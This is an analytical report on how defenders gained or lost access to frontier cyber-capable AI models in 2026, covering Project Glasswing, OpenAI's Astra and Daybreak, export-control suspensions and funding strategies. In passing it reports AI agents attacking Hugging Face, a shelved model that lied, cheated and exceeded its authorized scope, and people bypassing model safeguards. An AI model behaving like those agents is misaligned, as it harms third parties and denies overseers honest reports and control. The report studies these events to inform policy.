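The members quickly found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* post (May 22, 2026) reports that several members were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs and protects much of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Outsiders can't check the members' total, because Anthropic is withholding most of the details until users have had time to install the fixes.

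The public record is better for open-source software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and publishes running totals on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the number of reports and patches on May 22 in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list. The November figures come from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) and include flaws that other Claude models found.

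| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details, and most of that time remained. It also said that some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so it may miss those patches. By November, the 90 days had run out for every flaw reported in May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, nearly 1,000 of the flaws would still have had no known patch after more than five months.

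Human work is the slow part. Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic usually wants one of six outside security firms to reproduce it, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 possible flaws and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. That left about 28,000 possible flaws that no outside firm had reviewed and no maintainer had received.

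Maintainers then have to design, test and release a repair. Several told Anthropic that they were badly overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only patched flaws. Between May 22 and November 2, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three known patches a day. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the reports they already had, although they will judge some of those flaws too minor to fix.

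Some reported flaws don't need urgent attention. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months into the project. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a common tool for transferring data, and curl's maintainer confirmed one as a vulnerability. Garrity also found only 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 421. Anthropic's totals are therefore better evidence of how many reports the model produces than of how much danger it has removed.

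Companies that repair their own code moved much faster. In early May Anthropic released Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. In three weeks, business customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, maintainers had patched only 97 of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty, but paid engineers and a weaker model seem to have repaired more than overworked volunteers and a stronger model.

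Most of the funding Anthropic announced was in model credits, which did not match this bottleneck. Its launch package included $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. Anthropic also hired the six review firms, so its total support for human work was more than $4 million. But the $35 million fund for open-source security that it announced in August again consisted of Claude credits. Credits help with writing patches, and many Glasswing members use Mythos for that, but a volunteer still has to find time to review the patches.

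### The White House's objection

In late April Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organizations to Glasswing, for a total of about 120. The White House objected. A Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, gave two reasons. People familiar with the matter said officials had told Anthropic they were concerned about security. One of those people said some officials also feared Anthropic lacked the compute to serve that many more users without hampering the government's own use of the model.

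The security objection had some basis. Lowenkron and Anderson (2026) report in Bloomberg's *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* that a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos the day Anthropic announced it. Every new member gives outsiders another possible way in. An administration official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House opposed the plan, but the article relies on the Journal's reporting for the compute concern.

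That worry became more prominent as other outlets repeated the story. It appears in the headlines of The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* and The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, but neither article names an independent source for it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, had also speculated that Anthropic limited the rollout partly because it had less compute than its competitors.

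Anthropic rejected the claim. "Compute is not a constraint", a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, adding that the company was discussing further members with the government. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, and it had rationed Claude to paying subscribers a month earlier, during the wider compute shortage. The statement can't have been true of the whole company, but it could have been true of Mythos, because Anthropic could have taken chips from other uses.

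A rough calculation supports Anthropic. If the 70 newcomers had received credits at the same rate as the first 50 members, their credits would have been worth $140 million. Even if running the model cost Anthropic as much as it charged, that would be about 1.6% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. At Anthropic's usual ratio of revenue to serving costs, the share would be about 0.2%. However, members may have used more than their credits covered, and government users could still have faced delays if many members ran large scans at once.

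Anthropic's later decisions also make a severe compute shortage less likely. Five weeks after the dispute, it admitted about 150 organizations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. A week after that, it began selling a model of the same class to the public. New chips may have arrived by then, or the newer model may have needed less compute. Security is still the better-supported explanation for the White House's objection. The only evidence that a compute shortage affected Mythos is one anonymous source and some officials' beliefs.

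### Government priority over private defenders

The administration wanted priority access to Mythos despite its earlier break with Anthropic. In February President Trump ordered the government to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, after the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The two sides had fallen out because Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude without conditions. By late April the National Security Agency (NSA) was nevertheless using Mythos, and the White House was looking for a way to bring Anthropic back into government.

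Having priority did not guarantee that agencies could use the model. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, reported on June 10 that agency technology leaders still had no clear direction on how to get the model and use it on their networks. Holding back private users would have done little for those agencies. Agencies also depend on software that private companies and volunteers maintain, so fixing Linux or Firefox protects government computers too. Some of the government's use may not have been defensive, since the NSA spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones.

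The April dispute suggests that if compute is scarce in the critical period, a private defender's priority for access could depend on officials as well as the developer. The White House's influence grew over the following months. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

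### How long defenders waited

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the 150 additional members on June 2, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. They came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organizations. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. If the 70 organizations from the April plan were among the 150, the White House's objection delayed them by about five weeks.

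The Financial Times reported that the expansion also gave access to NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). All the countries listed in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*, including Canada, Germany, India and Japan, have close relations with the United States. Hospitals and power grids in other countries run much of the same software, but their defenders had to rely on fixes made by others or on weaker models.

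On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model that anyone could buy. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked the model's answers in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and in most cases had the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 reply instead. Security teams therefore got little of the ability that made Mythos special, though programmers could still use Fable 5 to write better code. Vetted partners received Claude Mythos 5, an improved version for security and biology. Anthropic suspended access on June 12, according to Cyber Security News, and restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations after the US government approved.

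On August 21, Anthropic began running Claude Security's scans on Mythos 5, so many more companies could benefit from the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers on its Enterprise plans could submit their own code and get back a list of flaws with suggested repairs. They could not give Mythos other instructions, which made it much harder to misuse.

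Individuals had to wait until October 6. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Security teams, independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as checking whether a flaw is real. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. Firms that carry out authorized test attacks can apply for the middle level, which allows up to 75 users, and Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level with the US government and sets no deadline for a decision.

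| Defenders | What they could use | From | Wait after April 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Glasswing members, about 50 | Mythos Preview | April 7 or earlier | none |
| About 150 more organizations | Mythos Preview, after security checks | June 2 | at least 56 days |
| Any paying customer | Fable 5, with most advanced security work blocked | June 9 | 63 days |
| Claude Enterprise customers | Mythos 5 scans of their own code | August 21 | 136 days |
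| Small teams, researchers and maintainers | Mythos 5.1, after an application | October 6 | 182 days plus review |

Some maintainers may have gained access sooner through the separate program for open-source projects. Everyone else in the last row waited about six months, half of Cotra's twelve-month critical period.

Price did not keep them out. By November, vetted users paid $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, 68% less than Mythos Preview had cost in April. A small security firm could probably have afforded an audit at either price.

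### What exclusion cost the defenders

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. If that means at least 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 members were at most one in a thousand. The members were far more important than the average defender, since a repair by Microsoft or the Linux developers protects everyone who installs it. But Microsoft doesn't fix the software that a regional hospital or a small payments company wrote for its own use.

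How much the others lost depends on how far Mythos was ahead of the models they could buy. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models and criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details outsiders need to judge this. Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests a large advantage, but Mozilla may have searched harder or used better tools the second time. The outside tests that Anthropic cites mostly measure how well models carry out attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks on computer networks. The security company XBOW found a significant improvement on a test of breaking into websites.

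Anthropic concedes that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, so for ordinary flaws, excluded defenders lost less than the publicity around Mythos implied. Volunteers with hundreds of unread reports might have gained almost nothing from a model that produced more of them. Exclusion mainly hurt organizations that had engineers ready to repair their own code and faced attackers skilled enough to exploit the flaws that weaker models miss. A utility with a good security team, for example, waited at least eight weeks for access.

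### How much of a head start the members got

The members' advantage over attackers began on April 7 and will end when attackers get a comparable model. On June 2, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release it without safeguards. On that forecast, the first members had 8 to 14 months to repair their systems, the June group had 6 to 12, and a maintainer who joined in October had about 2 to 8. Defenders admitted later had less time to prepare because the delay did not also hold back attackers.

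Anthropic's forecast may have been too optimistic. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that summer, about three months after Glasswing began. In November Anthropic listed a score of 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for its own Mythos 5.1, although the two scores come from different tasks. Now that a rival has a similar model, Anthropic's restrictions alone can no longer keep the capability from spreading, although the rival's model would arm criminals only if it leaked or its safeguards failed.

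Mozilla made good use of its head start, and other members with large engineering teams probably did too. A public release in April would have given attackers the same model before those 271 Firefox repairs reached users. The intruders from the online forum got past the restriction from the start, but a small group is a much smaller threat than every criminal who could have paid for public access.

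In open-source software, most of the head start has gone to waste so far. About seven months after the launch, maintainers were known to have released patches for only one in eight of the reported flaws, and users still had to install them. Long delays also allow other people to find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 in the ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, and an attacker could have found them first just as easily. Anthropic would have needed more reviewers and maintainers to use the time better. Recruiting and training them takes months, but that work could have started before anyone had a Mythos-class model.

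The restriction could also have hurt other defenders less. Claude Security existed by early May, but Anthropic did not use Mythos for the product's scans for another 16 weeks. Switching earlier would have let companies repair their code without direct access to the model. Anthropic had reasons for caution. A thief could submit stolen code as his own and receive a list of its weaknesses, and scanning for thousands of companies would have needed far more compute than serving 70 new members. Even so, much of the tradeoff between helping defenders and arming attackers arose because Anthropic gave people either full use of the model or none.

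## Strong models withheld, limited or suspended in 2026

The staged release of Mythos was one of several times in 2026 when defenders could not use AI labor that already existed. Between June and November, developers also sold a model without some of its abilities, switched models off after releasing them, and shelved a model they had planned to sell within weeks. In each case, a developer or the US government had judged a very capable model's safeguards too weak to prevent human misuse or unauthorized actions by the model.

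| What became unavailable | Who went without | For how long | Next best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities | Most OpenAI customers | From early September, with no announced end | GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved users |
| Claude Fable 5 | All customers | June 12 to July 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted partners | June 12 to June 26 for some US organizations, longer for others | Probably Mythos Preview |
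| OpenAI's most capable models, when using tools | OpenAI's own researchers | September 20 to October 1 | Less capable OpenAI models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Customers, who would have had it in October | Until GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on November 17 | GPT-6 Astra |

How much a defender loses depends on the fallback as well as on the length of the interruption:

lost working days = days without the model × (1 − daily output of the fallback ÷ daily output of the missing model).

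A team whose fallback model does 80% as much useful work as the suspended one loses about four days of work in a 19-day suspension, and a team whose fallback can't do the job at all loses all 19. Nobody has published this percentage for any of the five cases, so readers have to infer the losses from what the developers disclosed.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Daybreak program

OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. It defines a Critical model as one that can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), most customers would therefore get Astra without its advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers could use those abilities at launch. Vetted security teams would get access later through a program called Daybreak, but OpenAI set no date.

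OpenAI had reorganized its Daybreak security project in August, warning that defenders had "a narrowing window to prepare", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*. Its Blue tier is for defenders, and its Red tier is for authorized teams that test systems by attacking them. Approved users could also get GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that readily complies with authorized requests to look for flaws, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

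Everyone else could use Astra for ordinary programming, which includes some defensive work. OpenAI expected its safeguards to interfere with users' work more than it wanted in the long run. They sometimes stop legitimate security work, as well as long tasks unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action and continue. When a customer's own software calls the model, the task ends, so a team could leave an audit running overnight and find that it stopped after ten minutes.

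Astra was probably much better at attack work than OpenAI's previous models. OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general-purpose model, on 20 recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra turned far more of them into working attacks and used far fewer tokens. The test is weaker evidence of how well the models find and repair flaws, and it did not include GPT-5.6-Cyber. Some excluded defenders also had an alternative, since Claude Enterprise customers could already have a rival model, Mythos 5, scan their code.

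In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it says beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. A limited number of Daybreak Red customers got it first, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which summarizes reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch. In a $1.2 million demonstration, the model prepared patches for 948 potential flaws in the Linux kernel, at about $1,270 per flaw. Many companies could pay that for their own software if OpenAI let them use the model.

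OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. That is a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thinks will need such abilities. Some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

Large public bodies have done better. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. At Epoch AI's figure of 0.8 to 8 million tokens per day of software work, that would equal 37,500 to 375,000 working days, although the total includes text the models only read. The EU's cybersecurity agency used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and developers have published fixes for all four. Poland's computer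 emergency team found six flaws in MikroTik router software, with people directing the search and testing each result on real equipment.

One of OpenAI's two ways of reaching organizations without such resources is to let approved security companies use the restricted models on a client's behalf, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. The client gets the findings without access to the model, which partly avoids the all-or-nothing choice that delayed wider use of Mythos. The number of clients depends on how many skilled people the security companies employ.

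In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI also promised $1 billion for subsidized access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. If spent entirely on output from GPT-6.2 Astra at the list price of $40 per million tokens, that would buy 25 trillion tokens, only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI's models produced in a single day in October 2025. Astra's tokens may take more computation than those did, but spread over a year, the program would still use a small part of OpenAI's capacity. The need to vet defenders and train them to use the models seems more likely to limit the program than a lack of chips.

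### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12 the US Department of Commerce put Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls on national security grounds. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

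The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) puts the suspension at 19 days.

Most customers probably lost little. They had had Fable 5 for only three days, so few could have built much work around it, and they still had Claude Opus 4.8. Programmers lost a better tool for writing and fixing code, but security teams lost little because Fable 5 had been passing most of their requests to Opus 4.8.

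The suspension doesn't seem to have kept much from attackers either. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center examined its safeguards before and after the changes and judged them extremely strong.

Mythos 5 was a bigger loss because its users defended important systems. Some American organizations got it back after 14 days, but on June 30 Anthropic was still discussing access for its other domestic and international partners with officials. The controls covered only Anthropic's newest models, so members of Project Glasswing could presumably go back to Mythos Preview while they waited. A defender who had just joined, without an earlier model set up, would have lost more.

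Fable 5 was also slightly less useful when it came back. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Much of the loss was avoidable under the same order. If Anthropic had already had a reliable way to check nationality, American users could have kept both models. Building such a check doesn't require future AI labor, and a defender gains nothing by waiting for the order.

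### When OpenAI's researchers lost their own models

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company fairly quickly restored a limited way to execute code, then decided job by job what could resume. On August 18, a significant number of jobs that used Astra were still waiting to move to more secure environments.

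A second interruption began on September 20 and covered training, evaluation and tool-using inference with OpenAI's most capable models, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026). That source is a machine-written summary of a news report, so it is weak evidence for the details. OpenAI later said it had resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference of our frontier models" on October 1, after 11 days, as quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which supports the main point. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the triggering incident to September 2, but an 11-day pause that ended on October 1 is consistent with a September 20 start.

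OpenAI has resumed training its frontier models, but without internet access. It intends to keep this restriction until it has adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

The 11 days included eight working days. At August's rate of 3.1 days of agent running time per researcher for each working day, OpenAI would have lost about 25 days per researcher if all its agents had depended on the paused models. The actual loss was almost certainly smaller, because researchers could use older models for some of the work, much as they had found other uses for Astra's chips in August. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for the loss.

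Customers seem to have been unaffected. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, during the same period. For a few days, companies that paid for GPT-6 Astra may have had better access to a strong tool-using model than the researchers who built it.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be a big improvement over GPT-6 Astra, above all in handling tasks without human help. The company canceled the release at the end of September because the model did not meet its safety standards, according to a New York Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

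ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor but fell short on staying within its authorized scope and on telling users what it had done. These faults cancel part of the gain for defensive work. A hospital could save a lot of staff time with an agent that audits its network for days without help, but someone would have to check everything the agent did unless it stayed within the systems it had permission to examine and reported its work honestly.

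GPT-6.2 Astra, released about seven weeks after the cancellation, gives a rough idea of what customers missed. It scored 5.2% higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of agents' work, at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). If GPT-6.1 had been equally cheap, a defender with a fixed budget could have bought three times as much work during the delay. This estimate is probably too high, since OpenAI had more time to improve GPT-6.2. The delay lasted between two and a half and seven weeks, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have been released.

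OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 internally. Outsiders usually learn about unreleased models only when a developer decides to mention them. In July, for example, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that some of its staff had been using an unreleased model for long-running tasks, and that the company had paused their access.

### When a developer keeps its best model to itself

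Ajeya Cotra's forecast about access, in her interview with 80,000 Hours, depends on how far ahead the leading developer is. A company with a one-month lead that refuses to sell its best model will lose customers and revenue to a rival with nearly the same product, and its investors will complain. With a much larger lead, it can sell a weaker model that still beats everything else on the market and use its best one privately to build the next. The fictional company in *AI 2027* does this.

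A leading company that keeps its best AI secret gives up some profit. But it may be running on investors' money anyway, and if AI keeps improving AI, it could end up with a superintelligence that gives it as much power as a state. Cotra points out that this plan would cheat the investors, who expect a return. If they knew what the company was doing, they would press it to sell its AI, and it couldn't tell them all about a secret superintelligence without the news leaking.

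She expects a close race when the critical period begins, because the leading companies seem to have few lasting advantages over one another and OpenAI's early lead has already shrunk. She is much less certain about what happens after that. When AI speeds up its own development, whoever reaches each stage first also accelerates first. A one-month lead matters little at today's pace, but if a month of research produced ten months of progress, the same lead could be large enough to make secrecy attractive.

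OpenAI's behavior in 2026 mostly fits the forecast of a commercial race. It rated Astra "Critical" on September 1 and released it the same month. It also replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 within weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the replacement came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing doesn't prove that rivals or investors hurried the company, but it is what we would expect from Cotra's argument.

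OpenAI slowed down despite the competition. In August it held back training, while Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause its own most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that the disagreement could put them on different release schedules. OpenAI took that risk only briefly, restarting its largest run on August 28. A pause of several months would have been a much harder test of its willingness to fall behind.

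Another problem with the argument is that selling a model involves more than one decision. Developers in 2026 sold most of a model's abilities widely and rationed the rest. A company that buys Astra to write reports doesn't care whether the model will look for browser flaws, so OpenAI can satisfy most customers and investors without offering Astra's cyber abilities to everyone. Competition may therefore improve access much less for a small security team than for an ordinary business. It does seem to help security teams somewhat, since OpenAI and Anthropic both widened their security programs in the autumn.

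Cotra's account of prices and secrecy leaves out the government, which can block a sale that both sides want. The Commerce Department kept Anthropic from selling Fable 5 to eager customers for more than two weeks. Close competition among developers doesn't protect against such a block, although a defender with accounts at several of them would at least have had another strong model to use.

None of these cases looks like a company hoarding its best model to pull ahead. OpenAI gave safety reasons for withholding GPT-6.1, and the faults it described would have annoyed customers too. But a company that was hoarding would have reason to keep quiet, so the lack of known examples is only weak evidence that it isn't happening. If OpenAI's staff got Astra in late July, as the jump in their use of AI suggests, they had it for more than a month before customers did. Cotra wants developers to publish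 their highest internal benchmark scores every three months or guarantee that their internal models are not much better than their public ones. Quarterly reports could miss a six-week gap, but they would probably reveal one that kept growing.

### Does a pause free AI labor for defense?

A company that pauses training has spare chips, which it could use to run models for defensive work. This would give defenders more AI labor only if they are still allowed to run the paused models or if weaker models can do the work.

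Suppose a safety team gets 1,000 hours of work a week from the company's best model, and a pause frees enough chips for another 10,000. If the team can keep using the model and gets all the freed chips, it has 11,000 hours. If nobody can use the model and an older one does half as much work per chip, the team has 5,500. If other researchers also take the freed chips, it has 500, half of what it had before the pause. And if the team needs to study how the newest model behaves, extra chips running an older model won't help.

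Under Cotra's version of a pause, AI systems would stop improving AI but continue protective work. The export controls on Mythos 5 had almost the opposite effect. They took the model away from vetted defenders, and Anthropic mentions no limit on training its next model.

OpenAI's summer restrictions eventually came closer to what Cotra has in mind. The July halt depended on which tools a job used, so it would also have stopped safety experiments that needed to execute code. By August 18, OpenAI was moving safety and alignment jobs to the new secure environments ahead of other work, but those jobs had to wait for engineers to build the environments first.

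During the September pause, OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power to have AI agents search its research environments for weaknesses, according to Business Standard, and it repaired what they found before training resumed. Some of the flaws were in open-source software, and OpenAI reported them to the maintainers, which also benefited other users of that software. But OpenAI needed this work to end the pause, so it isn't evidence that research on the dangers of later models got more compute. The published accounts also omit which models did the searching and how many of the chips came from paused training.

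Defenders outside OpenAI gain nothing from its spare chips unless the company sells or donates the AI labor those chips could run. OpenAI said in November that it was devoting a significant amount of frontier compute to finding and patching flaws in open-source software for free, but the pause had ended a month earlier. A pause at one company only gives everyone more time before that company's next model arrives. It doesn't slow attackers who use other models.

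Cotra would rather stretch a one-year transition over ten years or more, in small steps, than stop for ten years and then jump. Models slightly better than today's might be much more useful for biodefense without yet being uncontrollable, and each small step would give people a chance to use such models. A developer that pauses in this way must first decide which defensive jobs may continue and build secure environments for them. OpenAI was still moving jobs about a month after the attack on Hugging Face.

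## Buying or reserving AI labor in advance

Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of Coefficient Giving's grant money pays salaries. In a few years, AI may do the work better than most of the people the foundation funds, and she thinks most of the grant money might then go to model usage or rented chips. The foundation might keep billions of dollars ready for the critical period and spend them very quickly once that period begins.

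The change would start small. The foundation already pays for many grantees' ChatGPT subscriptions and usage, and Cotra would track this spending separately to see whether its share of the budget grows as fast as the models improve. A foundation that spends 2% of its grants on AI labor and wants to reach 50% in six years would have to raise that share by about 70% a year. She would also have grantees repeatedly test whether AI can do their work, and would move money toward fields where it can. If AI proves very good at mathematics, more of the safety budget might go to mathematical approaches.

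Foundations aren't set up to spend billions quickly. A grant proposal at Coefficient Giving usually starts with a fairly junior employee and passes through several layers of managers. Nobody would trust that process with a billion-dollar decision, and Cotra doesn't yet know what should replace it. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, could imagine himself delaying for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. The decision would be even harder if AI became excellent at safety research but stayed bad at grantmaking, because the foundation's staff would not see the change in their own work. A foundation could shorten the delay by deciding in advance what would trigger the spending, such as a model completing a set share of its grantees' tasks.

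A buyer also needs work that AI can do. Forethought advises people to look for self-contained tasks with clear inputs and outputs, collect examples of good work, and develop ways to grade results. People can do all of this before the models are good enough. Without this preparation, a buyer could spend a large budget on output that nobody can check.

### Protecting the budget against rising prices

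Cotra suggests that a foundation hold some assets that gain value when compute becomes expensive, such as Nvidia shares. How well this works depends on how closely the assets follow the price of AI labor:

purchasing power left = (1 − h + h × g) ÷ p,

where h is the share of the fund in compute-linked assets, g is the factor by which those assets grow, and p is the factor by which the price of AI labor rises.

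Suppose a fund holds $100 million in compute-linked assets and AI labor costs $10 an hour, so it could buy 10 million hours today. The assets then double in value while the price of AI labor triples to $30 an hour.

| Share in compute-linked assets | Value of the fund afterwards | Hours it can buy | Purchasing power left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $100 million | 3.3 million | 33% |
| Half | $150 million | 5 million | 50% |
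| All | $200 million | 6.7 million | 67% |

The fully hedged fund can buy twice as much as the one that kept cash, but it has still lost a third of its purchasing power. To still be able to buy all 10 million hours, it would have to borrow another $100 million at the start and invest that too. If the assets then fell by half instead of doubling, the fund would have nothing left after repaying the loan.

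The hedge can also fail without any borrowing. If a glut of chips halves both the value of the assets and the price of AI labor, the fully hedged fund can still buy its 10 million hours, although a cash fund could buy 20 million. But if the assets halve in value and frontier developers keep charging $10 an hour, the hedged fund can buy only 5 million. In the autumn of 2026, chip rents rose while Anthropic's token prices fell. A foundation that owned chips and bought Claude would have gained from both changes, but rents and prices could just as easily move the other way, and it would then lose on both.

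Shares are a less reliable hedge than chips because their price depends on the profits investors expect over many years, so Nvidia's shares could fall in the same month that rents rise. Shares in Anthropic might follow the price of frontier AI labor more closely, since the company earns more when it can charge more. But a foundation that funds safety research and owns those shares would have a financial interest in a company its grantees may need to criticize.

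### Owning the chips

In the most extreme version of Cotra's hedge, the foundation owns chips, rents them to businesses in normal times, and takes them back for defensive work when the critical period begins. A thousand H100s would bring in about $24 million a year at October's rate of $2.74 an hour, before the cost of electricity and upkeep. When the foundation takes them back, they provide 24,000 chip-hours a day whatever the market price is. That is 6,000 hours of AI labor a day at the first section's hypothetical rate of four chip-hours per hour of human work.

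The leases would need to let the foundation recall its chips at short notice. Otherwise, a business with a three-year lease would have no reason to give them up when the foundation thinks the critical period has begun. Businesses will presumably pay less for chips they could lose when replacements are hardest to find.

Owning chips also doesn't give a foundation access to the best models. Developers have good reason not to let a foundation run their models on its own hardware, since anyone who copies a model's parameters from those machines can keep the model permanently. A safer deal for the developer would be to take over the foundation's chips, run them under its own security and give the foundation AI labor in return. Anthropic, for example, already rents chips from SpaceX. In a shortage, developers may also prefer an offer of chips to one of money.

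### What an access contract would have to say

A contract that promises "access to Claude" or "a million dollars of usage" would not cover most of the problems defenders had in 2026.

| Term | What the contract has to settle | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | How soon the defender gets a model after the developer's own staff do | OpenAI's staff probably had Astra for more than a month before customers did |
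| Abilities | Which restricted abilities the defender may use, and for what | Most customers got Astra without its advanced cyber abilities |
| Quantity | An amount of computation or a share of capacity, as well as a price | A fixed sum of money buys a third as much if prices triple |
| Priority | Whose work runs first when chips are short | Some Claude subscribers used up five-hour limits in 20 minutes |
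| Suspension | Which other model the defender can use, and how soon | Vetted partners lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks |

The defender should complete any security checks when it signs the contract, because Anthropic's review for the highest level of cyber access has no deadline. A short trial each year would show whether the defender's staff and software can use the amount of AI labor it reserved.

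The weak point of these contracts is enforcement. A court might award damages for a broken contract, but money is little help to a defender that can't buy the same AI labor elsewhere, and the ruling could come after the critical period has ended. Contracts with two developers give better protection than one contract with heavy penalties. Neither arrangement would override a government order like the export controls on Mythos 5.

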